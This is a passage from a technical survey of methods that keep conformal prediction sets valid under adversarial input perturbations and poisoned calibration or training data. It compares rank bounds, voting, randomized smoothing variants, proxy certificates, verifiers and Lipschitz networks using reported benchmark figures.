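An attacker needs fewer corrupted calibration examples to make the prediction sets useless than to destroy coverage. With n = 99, ten huge scores leave 89 clean ones, so the threshold, which is the 90th smallest score, is huge and every label enters every set. To push the threshold below all the clean scores, the attacker would have to control 90 examples.

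A defender who knows an upper limit on m can use the score of rank k + m as the threshold. Even after the attack, this score is no lower than the clean threshold, so coverage is still at least 1 − α. For n = 99 and m = 5, the new threshold is the 95th smallest score, and average coverage without an attack rises to 95%. This defense fails at m = 10 because there is no 100th score.

Zargarbashi and colleagues lessen this drawback by using the limits on what the attacker can do to each example. Flipping a label can only replace a score with the score of another label for the same image, and altering an image can only move its score as far as the ball permits. Their method considers every clean calibration set from which the attacker could have produced the observed one, and uses the most cautious threshold among them. Because the real clean set is one of these candidates, the prediction sets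 are at least as large as those it would have given. Standard optimization software finds the threshold in a few minutes.

On CIFAR-10, one maliciously flipped label reduced the ordinary predictor's coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and two reduced it to 85.9%. So few flips can cause losses this large only if the calibration set is very small. The certified threshold kept coverage at about 90%, while the average set grew from 1.41 labels to 1.58 with one flip and 1.62 with two. Certified sets also stayed fairly small when the attacker could move every calibration image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.12, averaging 3.17 labels. At a radius of 0.25, they averaged 7.32 of the 10 possible labels.

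### Partition and vote

In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) want to certify that an attacker cannot change the prediction set for a particular input, which goes beyond guaranteeing coverage on average. Their method splits the calibration data into parts, computes a prediction set from each part, and keeps the labels that appear in enough of these sets. It assigns each example to a part based on that example's content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, so adding or deleting one example does not move the others.

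With 22 parts and a 90% target, a label needs 18 votes to enter the set. Each corrupted example affects one part and changes at most one vote for a given label. A label with all 22 votes therefore stays in the set if four examples are corrupted, and a label with two votes or fewer cannot enter it even if 15 are. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 calibration images, more than 93% of the sets could not lose a label when the attacker controlled four examples, and more than 87% could not gain one when the attacker controlled 15.

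The proof of coverage on clean data assumes that the votes are independent. But they all concern the same new image, and an unusual image tends to fail in every part at once, so coverage can fall below the target. The Beta formula gives about 88% coverage for 22 parts of 99 examples each. The measured coverage in the experiment was 90.2%.

The rank bound also makes the certificates look less impressive. Four corrupted examples among 1,000 move the ordinary threshold by only about four ranks, which lowers coverage by roughly 0.4 percentage points. A user can check directly whether a given set would change if the threshold moved that far, and most sets would not. When the corruption is scattered over the calibration data, voting seems to add little to ordinary conformal prediction.

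Voting is more useful when the corruption is concentrated, as it can be in federated calibration, where several institutions contribute scores without sharing their data. Suppose ten hospitals provide 100 scores each, and one hospital is malicious. If a central server pools the scores, k is 901 and m is 100. The malicious hospital can reduce coverage to about 80%, or submit 100 huge scores to put every label in every set. The server cannot compensate by raising k to 1,001, because there are only 1,000 scores. If each hospital computes its own prediction sets instead, the same voting rule requires eight votes out of ten. The malicious hospital has only one vote, so it cannot remove a label that would otherwise have nine or ten. The coverage guarantee still requires the patients at the honest hospitals to be exchangeable with the new patient.

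Poisoned training data do not break the coverage guarantee, which holds for any model, unless the attacker knows the calibration examples and trains the model to do well on them in particular. They can still change individual prediction sets, and no rank bound limits the change. Scholten and Günnemann therefore also split the training data into 100 parts, train a classifier on each, and base the score on the classifiers' votes. The average set on CIFAR-10 then has 3.18 labels, compared with 0.94 when they protect only the calibration data. For just over 34% of the sets, they can certify that an attacker who poisons four training examples cannot remove a label.

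## How does adding noise to the input restore coverage?

To guarantee robust coverage, a defender needs a proven limit on how far an attacker can raise the true label's score by moving the input a distance r. A neural network rarely comes with a useful limit, because its output can change sharply between two images that look the same. Randomized smoothing creates one by adding random noise to many copies of the input and averaging their scores. This average changes slowly as the input moves, whatever network produced the scores, so the defender doesn't need to know how the network works.

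### Why the average changes slowly

Researchers usually add independent Gaussian (normally distributed) noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every pixel value. On CIFAR-10, they often use σ = 0.25, which makes an image very grainy. Across the image's 3,072 pixel values, this noise adds up to an ℓ2 distance of about 14, while the attacker in several of the experiments below can move the image by only about 0.125. The noisy copies of the attacked image therefore look much like those of the clean one, and the two distributions overlap by about 80%.

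Suppose that the score lies between 0 and 1, and let m(x) be its exact average over the noise around x. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Then for every altered input x̃ within distance r of x,

m(x̃) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(m(x)) + r/σ).

The bound comes from the worst possible score function. Among all functions with values between 0 and 1 and a given average at x, the one whose average rises most between x and x̃ is a step function. It equals 0 on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack, and 1 on the far side. If its average at x is Φ(t), its average at x̃ is Φ(t + r/σ). A real score function with the same average at x cannot have a higher average at x̃, and its average there may be much lower.

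With r = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, r/σ is 0.5. An average score of 0.5 can then rise to at most 0.69, and an average score of 0.85 to at most 0.94.

### Raising the threshold

Gendler and colleagues used this bound to build randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). They measure scores on the scale of Φ⁻¹(m), where the bound is simpler. On this scale, moving the input by r changes the smoothed score by at most r/σ. This maximum rate of change, 1/σ per unit of distance, is called the smoothed score's Lipschitz constant. The procedure has four steps.

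1. Train a classifier, preferably on noisy images.
2. For each calibration example, average the true label's score over many noisy copies of the image and apply Φ⁻¹.
3. Compute the threshold q from these smoothed scores in the usual way.
4. For a new input, compute the smoothed score of every label and keep those at or below q + r/σ.

With probability at least 1 − α, the true label's smoothed score on the clean image is at most q. An attack can add at most r/σ, so the score on the attacked image is at most q + r/σ, and the label stays in the set. In the earlier example with animal photographs, the threshold was 0.85 and the set contained every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the same threshold applied to averaged scores and were raised for r/σ = 0.5, the set would contain every label with an average probability of at least 0.06.

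The defender cannot tell which images an attacker has altered, so clean images also get larger sets, and their coverage exceeds the target. Gendler and colleagues found that the sets are often too large to be informative if the classifier has not learned to handle noisy images.

They also describe a way to use smoothing without enlarging the sets. A defender can keep the threshold at q and calculate the lowest coverage an attack could cause. Every example with a clean score of at most q − r/σ remains covered, so the share of calibration scores at or below that level gives the worst-case coverage. The defender learns this figure only after calibrating and cannot choose it in advance.

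### The sampling error

Nobody can compute the exact average over all possible noise, so RSCP estimates it from N noisy copies of the input. Gendler and colleagues left a bound on the estimation error to future work, and Yan and colleagues point out that the guarantee is invalid without such a bound. Only the exact average is certain to change slowly as the input changes, and the shift of r/σ does not account for error in the estimate.

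Yan and colleagues consider it impractical to bound the error for every calibration example, even though the threshold depends on all of them. If each of 10,000 bounds holds with 99.9% probability, the chance that all of them hold is about 1 in 22,000.

Their own method, RSCP+, treats the estimated average as the score. Each example gets fresh noise, so the estimates for the calibration examples and the clean new case are exchangeable, and the ordinary guarantee holds for them without any correction. The defender then has to allow for sampling error only on the new case, once to get from the clean estimate to the exact average and once to get from the exact average under attack back to an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, limits each error to

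b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

with probability at least 1 − β. RSCP+ keeps a label if its estimated score on the received image, minus b, is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + b) + r/σ). To make up for the two chances of failure, it calibrates at 1 − α + 2β instead of 1 − α.

Yan and colleagues chose β = 0.001 and N = 256, so b is about 0.116. This allowance is large on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rule applies it twice. At r/σ = 0.5, the formula admits every label once q exceeds about 0.64. To avoid this with the simple score of one minus the probability, a classifier would have to give the true label an average probability of at least 0.36 on about nine tenths of the images. Without further changes, RSCP+ returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

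Yan and colleagues obtained smaller sets by transforming the score before smoothing it. They first replaced each score with its rank among 500 additional labelled examples, as a fraction between 0 and 1. They then applied an S-shaped function that pushes ranks below 0.9 towards 0 and ranks above 0.9 towards 1. With their settings, a rank of 0.89 becomes about 0.02 and a rank of 0.91 becomes about 0.98. Few scores then lie near the threshold, so raising it usually adds few labels to the sets.

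This transformation reduced the average set size from 10 labels to 2.29 on CIFAR-10 and from 100 to 26.06 on CIFAR-100. A second remedy, which simulates the conformal procedure while training the classifier, lowered the CIFAR-100 average to 18.30 but did not help on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, sets built with the transformed simple score still contained all 1,000 labels until Yan and colleagues replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a bound that uses the observed variance, which reduced the average to 59.12.

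Increasing the number of noisy copies, N, also helps, but slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of N. Going from 256 copies to 4,096 reduced the average set on CIFAR-10 from 2.29 labels to 1.82. The classifier has to process every copy, so each prediction takes 16 times as much computation.

### Using the whole distribution of scores

RSCP and RSCP+ use only the average of the noisy scores, so their bound must cover the worst function with that average, which jumps between 0 and 1. Real scores may vary much less. For example, if the noisy scores average 0.5 and never exceed 0.6, moving the image slightly cannot raise the average above 0.6, but the bound based on the average alone would allow 0.69 at r/σ = 0.5.

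CAS, short for "CDF-aware sets", uses this extra information. Zargarbashi and colleagues introduced it in the 2024 paper that also deals with poisoned calibration data. It divides the range of scores into small intervals and measures the share p of noisy scores at or below each boundary. An attack cannot reduce a share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). Together, these limits usually bound the average under attack more tightly than the average alone does. In their tests without a correction for sampling error, RSCP's sets were two or three times as large as CAS's at some of the larger radii.

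CAS can also do the robustness calculation during calibration. The defender raises each calibration score to the highest value it could reach within the ball and computes the threshold from these worst-case scores. The clean new case's worst-case score is exchangeable with them, and its score under attack cannot exceed that worst case. The defender can therefore compare the smoothed score of the received image directly with the threshold. This requires one bound per calibration example, computed in advance, whereas bounding the score at test time would require one for every label of every new image, or 1,000 per image on ImageNet.

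To account for sampling, CAS bounds the error on all calibration examples at once, which Yan and colleagues thought impractical. It gives each example a small share of the total permitted failure probability. This widens the error bounds less than one might expect from the figure of 1 in 22,000, because a bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the inverse failure probability. By Hoeffding's inequality with N = 256, the error bound for one example at 99.9% confidence is 0.116. For 10,000 examples to satisfy their bounds together at the same confidence, each bound only has to rise to 0.177. CAS uses a different inequality, but the same reasoning applies.

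Zargarbashi and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image. With corrections for sampling, their prediction sets on CIFAR-10 stayed small, while RSCP's grew to nearly all ten labels at large radii. Their ImageNet results left out these corrections, so their guarantee there holds only as the number of copies goes to infinity.

### Counting votes

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, reduced the number of copies by recording only whether each noisy score is at or below a cutoff c. Their method, BinCP, replaces the S-shaped function of RSCP+ with its limit, a step from 0 to 1. A label enters the set if its score is at or below c on at least a share p of the noisy copies.

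The defender fixes p (0.6 in the image experiments) and then chooses c so that the required number of calibration examples pass with their true labels. This is ordinary conformal prediction with a new score, the lowest cutoff at which the true label would get 60% of the votes, so the clean guarantee follows from the usual rank argument.

To protect against an attack, the defender lowers the required share of votes. If a label would win a share p on the clean image, its share on the attacked image is at least

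Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

For p = 0.6 and r/σ = 0.5, this is 0.40. If the calibrated cutoff were 0.85, the true label "fox squirrel" would normally need a probability of at least 0.15 on 60 of 100 noisy copies, but the robust rule would accept it with 40. A real implementation adds a margin for sampling error. The calculation doesn't depend on the image, label or network, so the defender does it only once, whereas CAS needs at least one bound per calibration example.

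Votes also make sampling error easier to control, because a count of yes and no answers follows a binomial distribution, which gives a tighter interval than general bounds for averages. On CIFAR-10, BinCP gave small sets with about 150 noisy copies, while the sets from CAS grew considerably with fewer than about 2,000. On ImageNet, CAS with 2,000 copies and a 90% coverage target returned every label once Zargarbashi and Bojchevski corrected for sampling error, so they compared the methods at a target of 85%. BinCP also accepts unbounded scores, such as a network's raw outputs, because it uses only which side of the cutoff each score falls on.

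They also tested a special kind of noise against attackers with an ℓ1 limit, meaning that the absolute changes to all pixel values add up to at most r. The defender can compute the votes under this noise exactly, so there is no sampling error to correct. When the defender uses Gaussian noise against ℓ2 attacks, the network still has to process about 150 copies of every image.

### One noisy copy is enough

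RSCP, CAS and BinCP are designed to ensure that if the set for the clean image contains the true label, so does the set for every attacked version of it. This requires a smoothed score for each image, which takes many noisy copies of the image to estimate. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) instead bounds the probability that the whole procedure produces a set containing the true label. Its method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the new image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter coverage target.

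On clean images the usual guarantee holds, because adding independent noise to every image keeps the examples exchangeable. To see what an attack can do, fix the calibration set, its noise and the new clean image, so that only the noise on the new image remains random. Let β be the probability that the set contains the true label (this β has nothing to do with the sampling error of RSCP+). Whether the set contains the label is a yes-or-no outcome that depends on the noisy image, so the bound for votes applies to it, and an attack can lower β to no less than

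g(β) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ).

The probability β differs between images and calibration sets, and conformal prediction guarantees only that its average is at least 1 − α. The defender needs a bound on the average of g(β). Knowing the average of β would not be enough for an arbitrary function g, but this g is convex, which means that its graph curves upwards. For a convex function, the average of the values is never below the value at the average, so

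average of g(β) ≥ g(average of β) ≥ g(1 − α).

The curve bends upwards because its slope, exp(zr/σ − r²/(2σ²)) with z = Φ⁻¹(β), increases with β. Differences in β between images therefore cannot push coverage below the value that the defender calculates from the average. Suppose that r/σ = 0.5, half of the images have β = 1 and the other half have β = 0.8, so the average is 0.9. An attack leaves the first half at 1 and lowers the second half to no less than 0.63, so the average stays at or above about 0.82. If all images had β = 0.9, the bound would be lower, at g(0.9) = 0.78.

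For a clean coverage of 90%, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and subtracting 0.5 gives 0.78. Φ(0.78) is about 0.783, so an ordinary predictor calibrated on noisy images at 90% is guaranteed only 78.3% coverage under attack. To guarantee 90%, the defender adds 0.5 instead of subtracting it and calibrates at Φ(1.78), or 96.3%. With 99 calibration examples, the threshold becomes the 97th smallest score instead of the 90th. No step requires estimating an average over the noise, so there is no sampling error to correct.

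The following table gives the average size of RCP1's sets on CIFAR-10, out of ten possible labels, for a robust coverage target of 90%.

| Radius r | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.16 | 2.68 |
| 0.12 | 2.65 | 2.94 |
| 0.25 | 4.18 | 3.74 |
| 0.37 | 10 | 4.50 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 5.30 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10 |

Increasing the noise level σ makes the images harder to classify, which enlarges the prediction sets at small attack radii r. But it also reduces r/σ, so the sets grow more slowly as the radius increases. The best σ therefore depends on how strong an attack the defender expects.

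The sudden jumps to ten labels occur because the calibration set is too small. At r/σ = 1.5, the stricter target is 99.73%, which requires at least 369 calibration examples. Each run calibrated on a tenth of 2,048 images, or about 205, so the procedure had to return every label. A few hundred more calibration images would probably have produced smaller sets at these radii.

With one noisy copy per image, RCP1 produced sets about as large as BinCP's with 64 to 128. BinCP produces smaller sets with more copies, so RCP1's advantage is speed. With a large vision model on ImageNet, RCP1 processed 5,000 images in about 2 minutes and 46 seconds, while BinCP with 128 copies took almost 6 hours. RCP1's sets seem only a little larger than RSCP+'s. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, RCP1 averaged 2.65 labels per set at a radius of 0.12 with one copy, and RSCP+ averaged 2.29 at 0.125 with 256, although the two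 experiments differed in other details.

### When the attacker knows the noise

RCP1's guarantee averages over the noise as well as the data. The attacker may know the model, the threshold and the clean image, but has to choose the altered image before the defender draws the noise. If the defender reuses the same noise, for example by fixing the random seed to make results reproducible, an attacker who knows that noise can break the guarantee. With the noise fixed, the network is deterministic, and the attacker can search for a small change to the image that defeats it.

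Fresh noise leaves another weakness if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If the set has a 90% chance of containing the true label on each new draw, the chance of at least one miss in ten attempts is 65%. A defender who can't tolerate a single miss should limit repeated queries or use a method with more noisy copies of the image, whose output varies less. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that RCP1's sets for the same image vary considerably more than BinCP's.

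### Limiting a loss under attack

The argument behind RCP1 extends to conformal risk control, where the defender limits an average loss instead of the probability of a miss. If a loss between 0 and 1 averages β over the noise, an attack can raise that average to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + r/σ). This bound is concave in β, so it also holds when β is averaged over images. To keep the expected loss below α under attack, the defender adds noise once to each calibration image and calibrates at Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ) instead of α.

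Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, where a program marks all pixels that might belong to a chosen type of object. The loss is the share of the object's pixels that the program fails to mark. They limited this loss to 15%, with radius r = 0.06 and σ = 0.25, so the formula gave a stricter target of about 10%. The robust version reduced the share of car pixels missed from 14.0% to 8.3%. For pedestrians, it enlarged the marked area from 18.9% to 25.2% of the image, though pedestrians occupied only 1.6%. The test was a single run with 100 calibration images and a small radius.

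### Certifying a single answer

Randomized smoothing began as a way to check whether an attack could have changed the output of a system that returns one label instead of a set. The smoothed classifier labels noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. If that label's share of the copies, p, exceeds one half, no attack within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the result. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, this certified radius is 0.64.

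Most of the computation again goes into estimating p. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard procedure uses up to 100,000 noisy copies per image. Certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor.

A second network, called a surrogate, replaces the noisy copies by predicting the vote shares from the original image. Conformal calibration finds a margin that the surrogate's overestimate of the winning share rarely exceeds. Subtracting this margin from the predicted share gives a cautious radius. The surrogate needs one pass per image, and the share of images with a correct, certified label was within 0.84 percentage points of the result from up to 10,000 noisy copies. Including the surrogate's training, the method uses less computation overall after about 100,000 queries.

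However, the proof requires the surrogate's input image to come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and an image that an attacker has already altered does not. The guarantee does not rule out that the attacker could choose a change that makes the surrogate overestimate the vote share. Park and colleagues can therefore certify the surroundings of an ordinary image with little computation, but their theorem does not justify trusting the radius that the system computes for an attacked image.

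*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) addresses this case with proxy certificates. A proxy is a test for whether to approve a prediction, and it takes little compute. In the paper's experiments, the proxy adds noise once to the received image and approves the predicted label if the model gives that label a probability above a threshold λ. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves a prediction that an attack has changed. The method limits the average rate of false approvals over future inputs to a chosen α, while a standard certificate protects each approved input separately.

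The defender calibrates the proxy on a few hundred unlabelled clean images, using the expensive certificate once on each. If the certificate succeeds, no permitted attack can change the prediction, so a false approval is impossible. The defender therefore counts only the images on which the certificate fails and the proxy still approves a noisy copy. They choose the lowest λ for which

(1 + number of such images)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

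The rate then stays below α when an attacker alters the new image, by the argument for risk control. For α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 2.7%, so at most 12 of 500 calibration images may fail the certificate but pass the proxy.

On ImageNet, with a standard network and these settings, the full certificate approved 70.1% of images and used 1,950 passes through the network for each. The proxy approved 56.1% with one pass each, and its measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. Both methods used another 50 passes to choose the label, so the totals were 2,000 and 51, a ratio of about 39 to 1. Zargarbashi and colleagues also ran the full certificate on the images the proxy did not approve. Together, the two approved 72.4% of images, slightly more than the certificate alone because the total includes the proxy's mistakes, and used 829 passes on average.

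The proxy becomes less useful as the radius grows. At r = 0.5, it approved 29.0% of images, compared with 54.7% for the full certificate. At r = 0.75, the stricter target is below 0.1%, and the defender would need about 1,200 calibration images to approve anything. A version that uses thousands of noisy copies during calibration, but still only one copy at test time, avoids this limit. With a larger vision model and 20,000 copies per calibration image, it approved 38.9% of images at r = 0.75.

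The approach also works for text, with random edits in place of Gaussian noise. On a task of sorting news articles into four topics, 89.3% of articles passed the full certificate and 70.7% passed the proxy when an attacker could insert one token (a word or part of a word). With three insertions, the figures were 61.8% and 23.9%.

Whether an average guarantee is good enough depends on what the user does with approved predictions. If errors are limited to 5% of all inputs and the proxy approves 56.1% of them, almost 9% of the approved predictions could be wrong. An attacker who alters only 1% of the images, choosing vulnerable ones, could succeed every time without exceeding the limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses in which occasional errors are tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the computationally intensive certificate.

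## Can coverage be restored by bounding the network itself?

Randomized smoothing uses only a network's outputs, so its bounds must allow for the worst function that could have produced them. A defender who has the network's weights can instead bound how far its output can move within the perturbation ball. This involves no noise or sampling error, but it is hard to get bounds that are both tight and fast to compute.

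### Verifying the scores

A neural network verifier takes a network and a ball of inputs and computes limits on every output. The simplest kind starts with an interval for each pixel value, calculates the interval of values that each neuron in the first layer can take, and continues layer by layer to the output. These limits are valid but often too wide, because the calculation ignores that neurons share the same pixels and can't all reach their extremes together. Exact verifiers avoid this but are too slow for large networks.

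Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, combine a verifier with split conformal prediction. Their method, VRCP, has two variants.

VRCP-I runs the verifier at prediction time. The defender computes the threshold q from clean images as usual. For a received image x̃, the verifier finds a lower bound on each label's score over the ball around x̃, and the prediction set contains every label whose lower bound is at or below q. In the animal example, "mongoose" had a probability of 0.06 and needed at least 0.15 to enter the set. It now enters if the verifier cannot rule out that some image in the ball would give it a probability of at least 0.15.

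The proof uses the symmetry of distance. If the attacker moved the clean image x by at most r, then x is within r of the attacked image x̃. The true label's lower bound is therefore no higher than its score on x, which is at or below q with probability at least 1 − α.

VRCP-C runs the verifier during calibration to find an upper bound on the true label's score over the ball around each calibration image. It uses the k-th smallest of these bounds as the threshold. At prediction time, the defender compares the received image's ordinary scores with this higher threshold. The proof is the same as for CAS with worst-case calibration scores, except that the bounds come from a verifier rather than noise.

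VRCP-C adds no work at prediction time, but it must be recalibrated if the radius changes. VRCP-I must run the verifier on every new image, but it can use a different radius each time.

Both variants also work for numerical predictions with conformalized quantile regression, whose interval runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q. VRCP-I replaces l(x̃) with its verified minimum over the ball and u(x̃) with its verified maximum. VRCP-C scores each calibration example by the larger of l_max − y and y − u_min, where l_max is the verified maximum of l and u_min is the verified minimum of u.

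Jeary and colleagues tested this on simulated games in which several agents move around a plane and a model uses the starting state to predict the total reward over five steps. In one game, a single-step attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.04 reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals to 74.5%, against a target of 90%. VRCP-I achieved 98.5% coverage with intervals about 75% wider than the ordinary ones, and VRCP-C achieved 96.6% with intervals about 64% wider.

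### Small radii and small networks

The next table gives the average set sizes that Jeary and colleagues measured on images attacked with PGD, with a 90% coverage target. The radii are ℓ2 distances.

| Dataset | Labels | Radius | Ordinary sets | VRCP-I | VRCP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.03 | 1.72 | 4.45 | 5.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.02 | 6.70 | 22.53 | 23.68 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.02 | 38.20 | 72.49 | 77.76 |

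These radii are tiny. At a distance of 0.02, the attacker can change about 26 of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values by one brightness step each. PGD did little harm within these limits, and ordinary sets still covered 87.8% to 89.0% of the attacked images, compared with 96% to 99.5% for the verified sets. This gap suggests that much of the increase in set size comes from loose bounds, although a better attack might do more damage than PGD.

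RSCP+, the smoothing method with a correction for sampling error, returned every label in all three tests. With its score transformation, its prediction sets averaged 8.36 labels on CIFAR-10 and 26.4 on CIFAR-100, but their sizes varied greatly with the data used to fit the transformation. This comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because Jeary and colleagues set the noise level σ to twice the radius and did not train their networks on noisy images. At a radius of 0.03, noise of σ = 0.25 would reduce r/σ from 0.5 to 0.12, although the network would need training on images with that much noise.

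The networks were small as well, with two to four convolutional layers. They correctly classified 76.5% of test images from CIFAR-10 and 29.7% from TinyImageNet. Verification took about 0.5 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 seconds on the larger CIFAR-100 network. For TinyImageNet, Jeary and colleagues switched to a faster verifier with looser bounds. They acknowledge that for large networks, exact verification is infeasible and approximate bounds are too loose to be useful.

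VRCP handles other kinds of distance, as long as the verifier supports them. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.001 (about a quarter of one brightness step), VRCP-I's prediction sets averaged 2.26 labels.

### Networks that cannot stretch distances

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, changing its input by some distance changes its output by at most L times that distance. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but for an ordinary network the product is usually far too large to be useful. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network.

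Some researchers therefore design networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The weights of the linear layers act roughly like rotations, which preserve distances, and the functions between the layers never increase distances (one such function sorts pairs of values). The whole network then cannot increase distances, however many layers it has.

Massena and colleagues use such networks in a method called lip-rcp. Let f_y(x) be the network's raw output for label y. The score is

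S(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f_y(x) − b)/T),

where the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and b and T are constants. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, so for every x̃ within distance r of x,

|S(x̃, y) − S(x, y)| ≤ L·r/(4T).

The defender adds L·r/(4T) to the threshold, and coverage follows by the same argument as for RSCP, where the shift is r/σ. The shift is the same for every image, so the defender can apply it during calibration or at prediction time with the same result.

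A tighter version applies the Lipschitz bound to the raw output before computing the score. If the ordinary threshold corresponds to a raw output of 0.50 and L = 1, the robust set at r = 0.02 contains every label with an output of at least 0.48. The constants b and T then have no effect on the result. Even this small adjustment may add many wrong labels to the set, because a network that cannot stretch distances also separates similar images of different classes less well, which may leave many wrong labels just below the ordinary threshold.

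On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.03, one such network produced sets of 1.72 labels on average, with 94.9% coverage. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.02 and a target of 90%, lip-rcp's sets averaged 111 of the 1,000 labels, with 97.4% coverage, and the method took 0.012 seconds per image. CAS, the smoothing method that uses the whole distribution of scores, returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.92 seconds with 1,024 noisy copies. Massena and colleagues again set the noise to twice the radius, so the result doesn't show how CAS would perform at its best noise level.

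The constraints add training time, about 10% in the TinyImageNet experiment. They add almost no time once the network is trained, because it can be stored as ordinary weights. The guarantee covers only ℓ2 attacks. It also excludes networks with standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, because these layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

### Auditing an ordinary predictor

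A defender who keeps the ordinary prediction sets still needs to know how far an attack could reduce their coverage. Massena and colleagues found an error in the calculation Gendler and colleagues proposed for this.

When an attack can raise a score by at most M, Gendler and colleagues use τ, the share of calibration scores at or below q − M, as a lower bound on coverage under attack. But τ varies with the calibration set, and the coverage it is meant to bound is an average over all calibration sets. Their proof uses a lemma that a new score falls at or below the τ-quantile of the calibration scores with probability at least τ. The lemma requires τ to be fixed in advance, but they compute it from the calibration data. This is a form of overfitting, because they use the same examples to set the threshold and to estimate its coverage under attack.

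The theorem fails in a simple case where clean scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an attack raises each by exactly 0.1. With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, average coverage under attack is exactly 80%, but the formula gives a "lower bound" above 80% for about a third of calibration sets. The error shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 5,000 examples, as in Gendler and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, τ would typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points in this case. Zargarbashi and colleagues repeated the mistake in the 2024 paper that introduced CAS. The mistake does not affect the robust sets in either paper, because those have separate proofs.

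The corrected audit uses a separate evaluation set of m independent examples.

1. Calibrate as usual and keep the threshold q fixed.
2. For each evaluation example, compute an upper bound on the true label's score within radius r.
3. Count the examples whose upper bound is at or below q.
4. Use the binomial distribution to convert this count into a lower confidence limit on coverage.

Massena and colleagues prove that the limits hold for all radii at once with probability at least 1 − δ over the evaluation set. Worst-case coverage can only fall as the radius grows, so controlling the error at m − 1 well-chosen radii is enough to cover the radii between them. Each limit at each of these radii is allowed an error probability of only δ/(2m − 2), because the audit gives an upper as well as a lower limit on coverage. The proof in their appendix widens each limit by a further 1/m, which the main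 theorem omits. This is 0.02 percentage points with 5,000 examples.

For example, if m = 5,000, δ = 0.0001 and 85% of the evaluation examples remain covered at some radius, the audit guarantees coverage of about 82% at that radius. The user can inspect the whole curve before choosing a radius. The guarantee also applies to the threshold actually in use, whereas robust conformal prediction normally guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets.

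The audit works with any valid bound on the scores, including one from a verifier. On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz networks gave less pessimistic results than a verifier applied to an ordinary network. Massena and colleagues could audit ImageNet only with the Lipschitz networks.

### Deterministic bounds or noise

The table below compares the two deterministic methods with RCP1, the smoothing method that adds noise once to each image. All radii are ℓ2 distances, and the coverage target is 90%. The methods use different networks, so differences in set size are not due to the bounds alone.

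| | VRCP-I | lip-rcp | RCP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The network's weights | A specially trained network | The network's outputs |
| Extra work per prediction | A verifier run | Almost none | Adding noise once |
| CIFAR-10 set size | 4.45 at 0.03 | 1.72 at 0.03 | 2.16 at 0.06 |
| Hardest dataset tested | TinyImageNet: 72.5 of 200 labels at 0.02 | ImageNet: 111 of 1,000 at 0.02 | ImageNet: 14.0 of 1,000 at 0.06 |
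| Coverage averages over added noise | No | No | Yes |

Zargarbashi and colleagues compared RCP1 with the published results of both deterministic methods at small radii on CIFAR-10, and RCP1 had the smaller sets. However, they used a diffusion model to remove noise from each image and then classified it with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, which had 97.9% accuracy, while Jeary and colleagues' network had 76.5%. The experiment therefore shows the practical value of a method that works with any model, because the defender can choose the most accurate one available, but it doesn't show that smoothing gives tighter bounds for the same network.

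Proponents of smoothing also argue that it certifies radii about ten times larger than deterministic methods do, such as 0.25 instead of 0.02. Massena and colleagues reply that earlier smoothing methods need a large number of noisy copies, and that theoretical work suggests smoothing's certified radii shrink when inputs have many dimensions. RCP1 largely removes the first objection, but its guarantee holds only on average over the noise. With a deterministic bound, an attacker gains nothing by submitting the same image repeatedly, and the defender has no random seed to protect.

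Lip-rcp seems the better choice for a small system whose developers train their own network and expect only tiny alterations. Only smoothing currently gives useful sets for a large pretrained model or a larger radius.

### Covering most perturbations

Both approaches protect against the worst alteration in the ball, even if it is extremely rare. Ghosh, Shi and colleagues, in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (2023), ask only for coverage under random perturbations:

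P(Y ∈ C(X + ε)) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability now also covers the random perturbation ε. This fits a noisy camera better than an attacker.

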